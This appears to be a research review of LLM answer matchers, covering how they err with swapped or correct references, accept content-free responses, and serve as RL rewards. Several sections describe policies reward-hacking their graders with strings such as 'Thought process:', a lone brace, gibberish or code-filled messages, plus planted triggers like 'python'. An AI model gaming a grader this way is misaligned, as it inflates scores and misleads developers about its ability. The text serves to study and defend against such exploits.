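They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one response with the original answer and another with the swapped one. This gives four pairings, shown here for a question about the number of University of California schools:

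| Reference | Response | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | 10 | Match |
| 10 (original) | 126 | No match |
| 126 (swapped) | 126 | Match |
| 126 (swapped) | 10 | No match |

Lee and colleagues tested thirteen GPT, Llama and Qwen models with the SimpleQA grading prompt. A random swap replaces the reference with an answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question in the set. In a plausible swap, the new reference is a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. Accuracy with each reference is the average over its two pairings, so a matcher that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

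The table shows six of them on SciQ with random swaps, where most models did worst. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns break down the errors made with the swapped reference.

| Matcher | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matches rejected | Mismatches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 86.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 85.3 | 16.1 |
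| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 52.9 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 |

GPT-4o's 49.8% doesn't mean that it was guessing. It rejected about 86% of the responses whether they matched the swapped reference or not.

Lee and colleagues' GPT-5 results don't support their conclusion that all the matchers show substantial drops and that this is a fundamental limitation of current models. GPT-5's largest drop across the four question sets and both kinds of swap was 2.8 points, and it had no drop on PopQA with plausible swaps. The conclusion fits the other models better, though the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B also lost less than 4 points in six of the eight tests.

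The random swaps are also a harsh test. One makes Joyce John II, who never played football, the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper. A person grading with that answer key would probably suspect a mistake. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell to 77.1% with plausible swaps, compared with 49.8% with random ones. Lee and colleagues reply that a matcher should follow the reference however odd it looks, which is reasonable, but few real answer keys contain errors like these.

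### Which errors raise a score

A matcher raises an examinee's score only when it wrongly accepts a response that doesn't match the reference, and lowers it when it rejects one that does. GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B mostly erred by rejecting matches, while the reasoning versions of Qwen mostly erred by accepting mismatches. Qwen-2.5-72B often made both errors.

In this experiment, however, the swapped references were false, so the mismatched answers that matchers accepted were true. If a real reference is outdated, a matcher that accepts the current answer doesn't follow its instructions, but it produces a score closer to the examinee's true accuracy.

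The harmful case is the reverse, where the reference is up to date and the matcher's knowledge isn't. For example, a country may have elected a new president since the matcher was trained. An examinee trained at about the same time is likely to name the old president, and the matcher may accept that answer even though the reference names the new one.

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions are like this, worth 5 points in total, and the error rates in the table apply to them. GPT-5 would give 4.9 points to an examinee with current answers and 0.4 to one with outdated answers. GPT-4o would give each about 0.7 points, so knowing the current answers would not raise the score. Qwen-2.5-72B would give 2.4 points for the current answers and 3.8 for the outdated ones, ranking the examinees in the wrong order.

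The actual effect is probably smaller. On FreshQA, swapping the reference harmed grading less for fast-changing facts than for facts that never change. Lee and colleagues suggest that models learn changing facts less firmly, so they are more likely to accept the reference. If so, matchers follow the reference best on questions where their knowledge is most likely to be out of date.

### Wrong answers with the correct reference

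The pairings with the original reference are closer to normal use, and some matchers made errors on them that clearly inflate scores. On SciQ, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 53.5% of the plausible wrong answers even though it had the correct reference. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 30.6% and Qwen-3-4B 12.3%, compared with about 1% for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The three open models had lower rates on the other question sets.

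Stored knowledge probably doesn't explain these errors. Lee and colleagues had asked all thirteen models whether each plausible wrong answer was correct, and kept only the answers that every model rejected. The matchers may instead have been too lenient about related answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reference says Iceland is made up of volcanoes and the wrong answer says glaciers, which a lenient matcher might accept.

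### How much stored knowledge explains

To test whether stored knowledge caused the drops, Lee and colleagues took the questions that each matcher had answered differently from the original reference (96 for GPT-4o on SciQ) and used the matcher's own answer as the swapped reference. The gap between the two accuracies almost disappeared, which they take as evidence that matchers follow a reference when it agrees with their stored knowledge.

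But this result also suggests that ordinary disagreements between the matcher and the reference do little harm. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the matcher's own answer. If stored knowledge usually overrode the reference, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference than with the swapped one, but it was nearly equal. The models may have had low confidence in their wrong answers. Some of the disagreements were also slight, such as "secularism" instead of the reference's "separationism".

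Lee and colleagues' other evidence supports their explanation better. Swapping a famous person into the reference lowered accuracy more than swapping in an obscure one. A model has probably learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to contradict a reference that says he played the Elephant Man, but it may have learned nothing that contradicts the same claim about an obscure actor.

Newer models can also have trouble separating their stored knowledge from the text they are given, even when told which to use. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models passages that agreed or disagreed with their stored knowledge. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its stored knowledge. When told to ignore the passage and use only its stored knowledge, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that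 knowledge and 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it.

These tasks are harder than matching, and conflicts made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. Comparing two short answers is closer to copying, which may be why GPT-5 did well with swapped references. But Sun and colleagues found that such conflicts led to wrong verdicts when a model graded free-text answers, so they changed most of their tasks to multiple choice.

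### Telling the matcher to follow the reference

Lee and colleagues tried several changes to GPT-4o's prompt. Explicitly telling the model to base its verdict only on the reference reduced the drop on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Adding examples with swapped references left the drop almost unchanged, at 49.2 points. Two grading prompts from earlier work didn't remove the problem either, and the drop was 74.3 points with one of them.

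Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict increased the drop on SciQ to 66.2 points. In one case, the swapped reference and the response both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The matcher wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the response incorrect. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and the matcher had overridden the reference in all of them.

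They conclude that written reasoning makes the problem worse with random swaps, but on PopQA it reduced the drop from 27.1 to 15.7 points. With plausible swaps, it reduced the drop on all four sets. Models trained to reason can also behave quite differently from GPT-4o with a reasoning prompt. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B was far more accurate with swapped references than the ordinary version.

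### Why matchers accept responses with no answer

Swapping the reference tests how a matcher treats responses that contain an answer. For content-free responses, such as a colon or "Solution", Zhao and colleagues ran two further experiments with Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. In the second, they kept the question, asked the matcher to write out its reasoning, and took the majority verdict of five attempts. The table gives the percentage of content-free responses each matcher accepted.

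| Question set | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and vote | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 34.6 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 34.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 23.9 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 | 22.1 | 6.1 | 51.6 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
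| Average | 66.8 | 11.6 | 50.9 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 40.4 |

Removing the question helped both models on every set. On GSM8K it eliminated the 72B model's false positives, but on NaturalReasoning the model still accepted half of the content-free responses. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere, because a matcher often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent. They didn't report how accurately the models grade ordinary responses without the question.

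Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw Claude 4 compare the reference with its own solution instead of with the response, which led them to suggest that large models do this. Such a matcher would accept a response containing only a colon whenever it solved the problem correctly. It would have nothing to solve without the question, so they consider the drop in false positives when the question is removed a partial validation of their suggestion.

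The drop is weak evidence for this hypothesis. On NaturalReasoning, removing the question eliminated about 85% of the 7B model's false positives but only about 20% of the 72B model's. Yet the hypothesis applies to the 72B model, while Zhao and colleagues describe the 7B model as comparing texts carefully. Their observation that removing the question has an especially strong effect on large models is true in percentage points. The hypothesis also can't explain why the 72B model accepted so many content-free responses on NaturalReasoning when it had no question to solve.

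If a matcher accepts an empty response when its own solution agrees with the reference, it should also accept fewer empty responses on harder problems. Zhao and colleagues' figures allow a partial test. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-o1 fit this prediction, but Claude 4, whose behavior prompted the hypothesis, accepted far more empty responses on AIME than on GSM8K.

The results with written reasoning fit the hypothesis better. Reasoning gives a matcher a chance to solve the problem, and with it the 7B model accepted 87.6% of the empty responses on GSM8K, 51.6% on MATH and 4.2% on AIME. Acceptance rates followed the same order for the 72B model and two Llama models that Zhao and colleagues tested the same way. This is probably the best evidence for the hypothesis in the paper, although the question sets differ in more than difficulty. A direct test would have each matcher solve the problems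 on its own, then check whether it accepts empty responses mainly on the ones it solved.

The hypothesis that the matcher compares the reference with its own correct solution fails for responses that contain an answer. Such a matcher would reject every response when the reference is swapped. In Lee and colleagues' SciQ test, Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 76.9% of the true answers and 47.1% of the swapped ones, so its verdict depended on the response. It might use its own solution only when the response contains no answer to compare.

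Matchers may accept whatever doesn't contradict the reference, which would fit the NaturalReasoning result but doesn't fully explain the GSM8K one. On GSM8K, removing the question cut the 72B model's acceptance rate for "Solution" from 87.6% to zero, even though "Solution" contradicts nothing in either case. Removing the question also changes the prompt's layout, which may matter too. More than one of these causes may be involved, and their importance probably varies with the matcher and the prompt.

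### Written reasoning and model size

Written reasoning is an unreliable defence against content-free responses. It lowered the 72B model's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the model improved only on the two general-knowledge sets and AIME, and did worse on GSM8K and MATH. It raised the 7B model's average from 12.6% to 40.4%. It cut LLaMA3-8B's rate on AIME from 82.0% to about 8%, but barely lowered it on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues changed the prompt and added the vote at the same time, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

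A larger model isn't reliably safer either. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5B) accepted the fewest content-free responses, but it agreed too little with human graders to be useful as a matcher (Cohen's kappa of 0.10). Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. The two LLaMA3 models had similarly high acceptance rates despite their difference in size, with 76.9% for the 8B model and 80.6% for the 70B model.

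Lee and colleagues found a similar rise among the larger Qwen models. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-7B accepted 3.8% of mismatches, the 32B model 31.9% and the 72B model 76.9%. This may be because larger models can answer more of the questions themselves and rely more on their own answers. But GPT-5 accepted only 8.2%, so not all strong models do this.

Training can matter as much as size. Lyu and colleagues compared a 1.5B model with a version of it fine-tuned for matching. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary responses, with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 versus 0.933. But it accepted an opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%.

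### When a reference helps

A reference can still help a model grade more accurately. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade correct and wrong answers to 500 questions from HaluEval, where each question has a single correct answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and the response, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 with the reference answer in place of the passage. Two repeat runs with the reference gave almost the same result.

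Part of the advantage arises because the correct answers repeated the reference, which made them easy to accept. Kumar and colleagues consider performance on wrong answers a fairer comparison. The model accepted 11.8% of wrong answers with the reference and 15.0% with the passage, so the reference still helped, but much less.

Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge without a reference did better when they removed the question. It marked 54% of correct answers as wrong when it saw the question, and 20% when it saw only the answer. They suggest that the question prompted the model to produce its own answer, which then acted as a reference. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so they couldn't establish the cause.

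The benefit of a reference depends on the task. When the model checked news summaries, giving it a correct human-written summary along with the original article lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences it marked as wrong from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a sentence can be accurate even if the reference summary leaves out that information.

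## Whether a tested matcher holds up as a training reward

A matcher can do well in tests before training and still fail as a reward. In several published runs, the policy learned to write text that its matcher wrongly accepted, even though the matcher was accurate on ordinary responses. In other experiments, policies learned well from rewards that were often wrong. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference less to how often errors occur than to whether the policy can find an error and repeat it.

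### How a verdict becomes a reward

In GRPO, the matcher's verdicts on a group of responses, often eight, become their rewards. The program then computes an advantage for each response, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

An update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The change is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

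Suppose a policy generates eight responses to a question that is too hard for it. Seven are genuine attempts with wrong answers, which the matcher correctly scores 0. The eighth is just the opener "Thought process:", which the matcher wrongly scores 1. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The opener's advantage is 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65, while each genuine attempt gets −0.38. The update makes the opener much more likely and all seven attempts somewhat less likely, including any that were nearly right.

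The effect depends on how many of the eight responses the matcher accepts:

| Responses accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

On an easier question, six genuine attempts might be correct and one wrong. The opener gets an advantage of only 0.38, the same as each correct answer. If all seven attempts are correct, every advantage is zero, so the policy isn't discouraged from writing the opener either. A false positive therefore has the strongest effect on hard questions, where none of the genuine attempts is correct.

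Over many groups, the opener spreads if it earns more on average than the policy's genuine attempts. If the matcher accepts the opener half the time, switching to it raises the average reward of a policy whose genuine attempts earn 0.3 on average, but lowers it for a policy whose attempts earn 0.8. A policy that has switched completely may be unable to recover, because its groups rarely contain a genuine attempt and a correct answer therefore has few chances to earn more than the opener.

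### A policy that wrote only opening phrases

This happened in the run that led Zhao and colleagues to study content-free responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from the WebInstructSub dataset, with Qwen2.5-72B as the matcher. They used REINFORCE, an older method than GRPO, with four responses per question and rescaled rewards. The numbers in the example above would differ, but REINFORCE also makes responses more likely when they receive higher rewards than others.

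During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the policy abruptly diverged from the starting model. A small penalty for diverging didn't prevent the collapse.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It had almost entirely stopped answering them. In 94.26% of cases it wrote only "Thought Process:", and in another 3.00% only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The matcher rated about 90% of the responses correct, so anyone who looked only at the reward would have thought that a small model had become excellent at answering these questions.

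A test with content-free responses would have given a warning, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of those that Zhao and colleagues later tried, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have. Gupta and Joshi cite training experiments from the team behind VerifyBench, in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with at least 92% improved it. Qwen2.5-72B scores above 92% on VerifyBench, so this run shows that high accuracy isn't enough for a training reward, though it may be necessary.

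### Single symbols and gibberish

Huang and colleagues compared several matchers as rewards for the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with eight responses per question. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and only the answers it rejected went to the matcher. Content-free answers fail the rules, so they still reached the matcher.

One matcher was a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, without special training. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o. A third was General-Verifier, the fine-tuned matcher that Zhao and colleagues tested. The table shows the trained policies' scores. The two mathematics columns give the average over six benchmarks, and the last column gives the score on GPQA Diamond after training on science and other subjects.

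| Reward | DeepscaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and original 1.5B model | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| Rules and fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The mathematics scores come from the best version of the policy saved during each run, so they don't reflect any later collapse. Even so, the fine-tuned matcher was a worse reward than the original on DeepscaleR and worse than the rules alone on the other two sets, although fine-tuning had made it more accurate on ordinary answers. On GPQA Diamond, the policy trained with it scored slightly below the 36.4 that Qwen2.5-7B had scored before training.

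To find out why, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a second grader. For each saved version of the policy, they sampled 1,000 training questions, had the policy answer them, and computed the reward again with GPT-4o's verdicts. If the policy is really improving, both rewards should rise together. On DeepscaleR, both rose until about iteration 450, when the fine-tuned matcher's reward rose sharply and GPT-4o's did not. Towards the end of training, GPT-4o's reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The two rewards separated after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. With the original 1.5B model, the two rewards stayed close throughout.

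Most of the responses that fooled the fine-tuned matcher were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. In one example, the reference answer is 0.3 and the policy's answer is just a brace. In its reasoning, the matcher treats the brace as the set {0.3}, filling in the 0.3 from the reference, and then equates that set with the number it contains. In another example, the matcher copies out a string of random characters and marks it equal to 2039191 without comparing the two.

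Which exploit the policy finds may depend on whether the matcher receives the whole solution or only the extracted answer. Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt for general-purpose matchers takes the whole solution, and solutions often begin with an opener such as "Thought process:". Huang and colleagues passed on only the extracted answer, where a brace is more likely to appear by accident than an opener. Neither team tested this explanation.

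### What a second grader can miss

GPT-4o was a reasonable choice as the second grader, because its verdicts on 1,000 ordinary responses agreed closely with those of two human annotators (kappa 0.93). But it also accepts some content-free responses, so it would have missed an exploit that fooled both graders.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study of judges for open-ended writing in which policies trained with judges that reasoned before their verdicts produced responses that also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them. The policies reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. A widening gap between two graders is good evidence of exploitation, but exploitation can also occur without one. Scores on questions that a program can grade provide a more independent check, and in Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs they supported the same conclusion as GPT-4o's grades.

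### Why tests before training missed the difference

Huang and colleagues also tested both 1.5B matchers on fixed responses. The fine-tuned matcher accepted symbols a little more often than the original (29.5% versus 23.6%) but gibberish about half as often (10.6% versus 20.8%). No one could have predicted from these figures that the policy would exploit one matcher but not the other.

Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original model's weaknesses. That seems unlikely, because the same policy found the same kinds of text when it trained with the fine-tuned version. A more likely explanation is that individual strings differ widely in ways the averages don't show. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, for example, a fine-tuned 1.5B model was far more likely than the original to accept an opening brace. Chance may also have contributed, since only one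 run used the original model as a reward.

General-Verifier also worked as a training reward despite a known weakness. It often accepts "Thought process:" as a correct answer, but policies trained with it outscored those trained with rules alone on all three sets.

A fixed test also covers far fewer responses than training does. Huang and colleagues tested each matcher on 6,123 responses, while each of their training batches contained 8,192 (eight for each of 1,024 questions). If each iteration used one batch, the policy had written about 3.7 million responses by iteration 450. A string that it wrote once in 100,000 responses would have appeared about every 12 iterations.

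In one training run, a matcher that had tested well also held up as a reward. xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted an average of 0.4% of the texts meant to fool it. When Huang and colleagues used it as a reward, the gap between its reward and GPT-4o's never exceeded 0.004. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 6.9 at step 50 to 21.7 at step 550.

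### Code in an agent's answers

Exploits can be more elaborate than a brace. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as sending messages or rescheduling appointments. A checker compares each action that changes something with the one a human annotator specified. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, such as the body of a message, a language model decides whether the two versions are equivalent.

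The benchmark's search tasks resemble ordinary answer matching because the agent can search freely but only the message with its final answer counts. When Froger and colleagues used the checker as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its answers on these tasks with strings of increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the checker's language model, which wrongly accepted the answers. The other tasks usually require several correct actions, so fooling the language model once would be less useful.

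The repair added a second judgment to the checker, about the style of the text, which worked the same way for every task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further ones. A style check suits this problem because code looks out of place in a message to a user, but it would be less effective against a short wrong answer in ordinary prose.

On 450 human-labelled trajectories, 99% of those the checker accepted were correct. But the agent began writing code only after training had rewarded it for doing so, and a sample collected before training would probably have contained nothing similar.

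### Errors that a policy can repeat

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the response, such as a phrase or a format. The policy can exploit a systematic false positive if it produces that feature often enough for the reward to reinforce it. It can't learn to cause random errors, because they don't depend on what the response contains.

Suppose one matcher accepts 10% of wrong answers at random. Another accepts only the wrong answers that begin with a certain phrase, which make up 1% of wrong answers before training. The second matcher looks better in a test at that stage. But once the policy learns to begin every answer with the phrase, the second matcher accepts every wrong answer, while the first still accepts 10%.

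The best controlled evidence for this view comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), in which Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a rule-based checker and trained policies on arithmetic tasks. With the accurate checker, the policy got 85.6% of questions right on the first try, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the checker also rewarded the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead rewarded opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

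The size of the damage depended on how much more reward a response earns with the trigger than without it, multiplied by how often the policy writes the trigger at the start of training. If a policy's genuine attempts earn 0.3 on average, a trigger that the matcher accepts 90% of the time gains 0.6. If the policy writes that trigger once in 10,000 responses, the product is 0.00006. A trigger that the matcher accepts 60% of the time gains 0.3, but if the policy writes it once in 100 responses, the product is 0.003, which is 50 times as large. This could explain why policies in Lyu and colleagues' runs often didn't start with the string that their matcher accepted most often.

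A policy can exploit a matcher even when the matcher accepts a trigger less than half the time. A trigger that works half the time adds little for a policy that can answer most questions correctly, but one that fails on most of them could gain a lot. In Huang and colleagues' fixed test, the fine-tuned matcher accepted symbols less than a third of the time on average, yet the policy still exploited it with a symbol during training.

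Systematic false negatives also change a policy's behaviour. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected answers in English, the policy learned to answer in Chinese. The switch earned the reward without making the answers wrong, so it did less harm than rewarding the response "python".

### Why policies can tolerate random errors

The formula for the expected score also gives the expected reward for a single response. An incorrect response earns FPR on average and a correct one earns 1 − FNR. If these rates are the same whatever the response contains, subtracting the group's average leaves only the difference between correct and incorrect responses, which is

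J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

If the matcher reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, both error rates are 0.4 and J is 0.2. Correct responses still receive a higher average reward than incorrect ones, 0.6 versus 0.4, but the gap is smaller than it would be without the reversals. At 50% the gap disappears, and above that incorrect responses receive more on average.

In some experiments, models still improved when many of the rewards were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on 500 MATH problems when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. In another experiment, reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within two points of a run without errors.

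Other results are less encouraging. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were wrong on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Reversing 10% of individual rewards, rather than the rewards for whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a third study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though part of that loss may have come from the training settings. The kind of error also matters. At the same J of 0.3, a policy trained to write code scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

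The more encouraging results support using a matcher that occasionally misjudges a paraphrase, but not one that accepts a brace or an opener. The second kind of error depends on what the policy writes, so some wrong responses earn much more than others and the formula's single J no longer applies.

Gupta and Joshi find that errors also do limited damage when they depend on the question but give the policy nothing to exploit. In one study, weak tests for programs raised the training reward by about eight points, while accuracy on other problems hardly changed. Wrong reference answers do more damage. When researchers replaced correct references with a model's own mistakes, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the references wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

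### Weak and strong graders with rubrics

Many questions have no single reference answer, so developers sometimes grade responses with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the model being trained earns more reward for meeting more of them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) compared weak and strong graders in this setting.

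Before looking at training, Gupta and Joshi compared a weak grader's verdicts with those of a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the weak grader had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8%. They then looked at criteria for which the policy began to receive credit during training. At first, 39% of these new credits were wrong, and the share rose to 65%. With a strong grader, the share did not rise in this way.

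The contrast between the two graders is more consistent with a policy that increasingly earns credit through the weak grader's mistakes than with one that is running out of criteria it can actually meet. Running out of criteria could explain part of the rise, because a constant number of errors would then make up a larger share of new credits, but it should have affected the strong grader as well.

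Using the strong grader to provide the reward still didn't guarantee better responses. When other judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the original model's to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out much of what makes a response good. This is less of a problem for answer matching when a question has one short answer, because the reference covers nearly everything that matters, but it could become serious for long explanations.

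Another rubric study in the survey suggests that an exploit can take hundreds of training steps to appear. The researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The policy exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, and did not exploit the other two, so a 60-step run would have made the judge look safe.

### Dependence on Qwen models and single runs

Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The policies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-7B, so their two examples cover only one kind of policy.

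The reliance on Qwen may make policies look more tolerant of reward errors than they are. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the 500 MATH problems, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. If a model improves on a benchmark whatever its reward, its improvement under a faulty matcher is weak evidence that the matcher is good enough for training.

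The same reliance may also exaggerate how readily policies exploit a reward. In one experiment, researchers first trained six models on examples that included a few cases of cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat heavily during reinforcement learning, while the others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. Larger policies might find exploits more easily, but the surveyed studies provide little evidence about them.

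Gupta and Joshi also warn that several central results, including those on rubrics, rest on a single run or on one pairing of policy and judge. When researchers repeated a run, the outcome could vary. In one case, the policy collapsed in about half of the runs, mostly into empty responses. A single stable run, such as the one with xVerify-3B, is therefore weak evidence that a matcher is safe to train against.

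## How to harden a matcher and report its errors

Developers can make a matcher harder to fool by changing its instructions, limiting the format of responses, retraining it, or combining it with rules or other matchers. However, Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost all of these remedies against just one kind of error, and that only seven studies had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. Some errors will remain with any remedy, so evaluators also have to measure them and correct the scores.

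### Grading instructions

A prompt can state what the matcher should do when a response names several answers, stays vague or declines to answer. Many prompts use SimpleQA's three verdicts (correct, incorrect and not attempted) but apply them differently. The original prompt, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, permits hedging and guessing if the response fully includes the reference. The wording reprinted in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also requires that the response contain nothing incorrect or contradictory. *SimpleQA Verified* revised these rules. *Cortex* (2026) and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) use their own shorter prompts.

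| Prompt | Several candidate answers | Vague answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct if the reference is fully included and nothing contradicts it | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | Graded on the candidate the response commits to; not attempted if it commits to none | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| *Cortex* | Incorrect if contradictory or if it adds a false claim | Not attempted | Not attempted |
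| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Correct if the response "covers" the reference | Incorrect, unless it "covers" the reference | Not attempted |

Under the *SimpleQA Verified* rule, "Madrid, or possibly Barcelona" should pass because it presents Madrid as the more likely answer. "Either Madrid or Barcelona" counts as not attempted, so that an examinee can't benefit from listing guesses. The last prompt in the table would probably accept both responses, and an examinee graded with it does best by listing every candidate it can think of.

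"Not attempted" can still be worth more than "incorrect". *SimpleQA Verified* ranks models by an F1 score that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. For C correct answers and A attempts on N questions, it simplifies to

F1 = 2C / (N + A).

An examinee with 40 right and 60 wrong answers out of 100 scores 80/200, or 0.40. If it replaces 30 of the wrong answers with lists of guesses that don't commit to an answer, its score rises to 80/170, or 0.47. Answering "I don't know" would raise the score just as much. These gains can still affect rankings. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.2, even though Claude answered only 19.2% of the questions correctly and Gemini 27.8%. The matcher had labelled 64.5% of Claude's responses as not attempted. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which adapts the SimpleQA prompt, reports this share as a separate "hedging rate"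 to show how much of a score comes from declining to answer.

These rules are sensible, but there is little evidence on how well they work against responses written to exploit them. *SimpleQA Verified* looked for weaknesses by grading each response ten times with the old prompt at a high temperature, which makes the verdicts more random, and then examining the responses on which the verdicts disagreed most. This is a good way to find confusing responses, but it misses any trick that fools the matcher all ten times. The responses were also ordinary attempts to answer the questions.

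Khatore and colleagues tested manipulated responses, but their matcher prompts had no rule for responses that give several answers. A useful experiment would grade their multi-answer responses with and without the commitment rule and compare both sets of verdicts with human grades. No published study appears to have done this. An instruction alone is not enough against content-free responses. Zhao and colleagues used a prompt that told matchers to reject incomplete answers, and GPT-4o still accepted 14.6% of the content-free responses.

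### One short answer

A required format leaves less room for padding. The examinee puts one short answer between tags, and a program passes only that answer to the matcher. *Cortex* grades an extracted answer, and Lelièvre and colleagues remove a model's reasoning so that its answer isn't lost in a long trace. Their prompt also lets an answer differ from the reference only in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing. This rule leaves very little to exploit, but the reference then has to list every acceptable synonym.

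Before matching, the program can also reject empty answers and those above a word limit, though neither check stops "Solution" or "Madrid or Barcelona".

Developers also have to decide how to score responses that break the format, and the choice can change the result considerably. On Lelièvre and colleagues' English multiple-choice benchmark, a program could read only 97 of Qwen3-1.7B's 137 answers, and 52 of those were correct. A language model then worked out which letter the other 40 responses meant, and 15 were correct. The score is 53.6% if the answers the program couldn't read are left out, 48.9% if the language model's readings are included, and 38.0% if those 40 answers all count as wrong.

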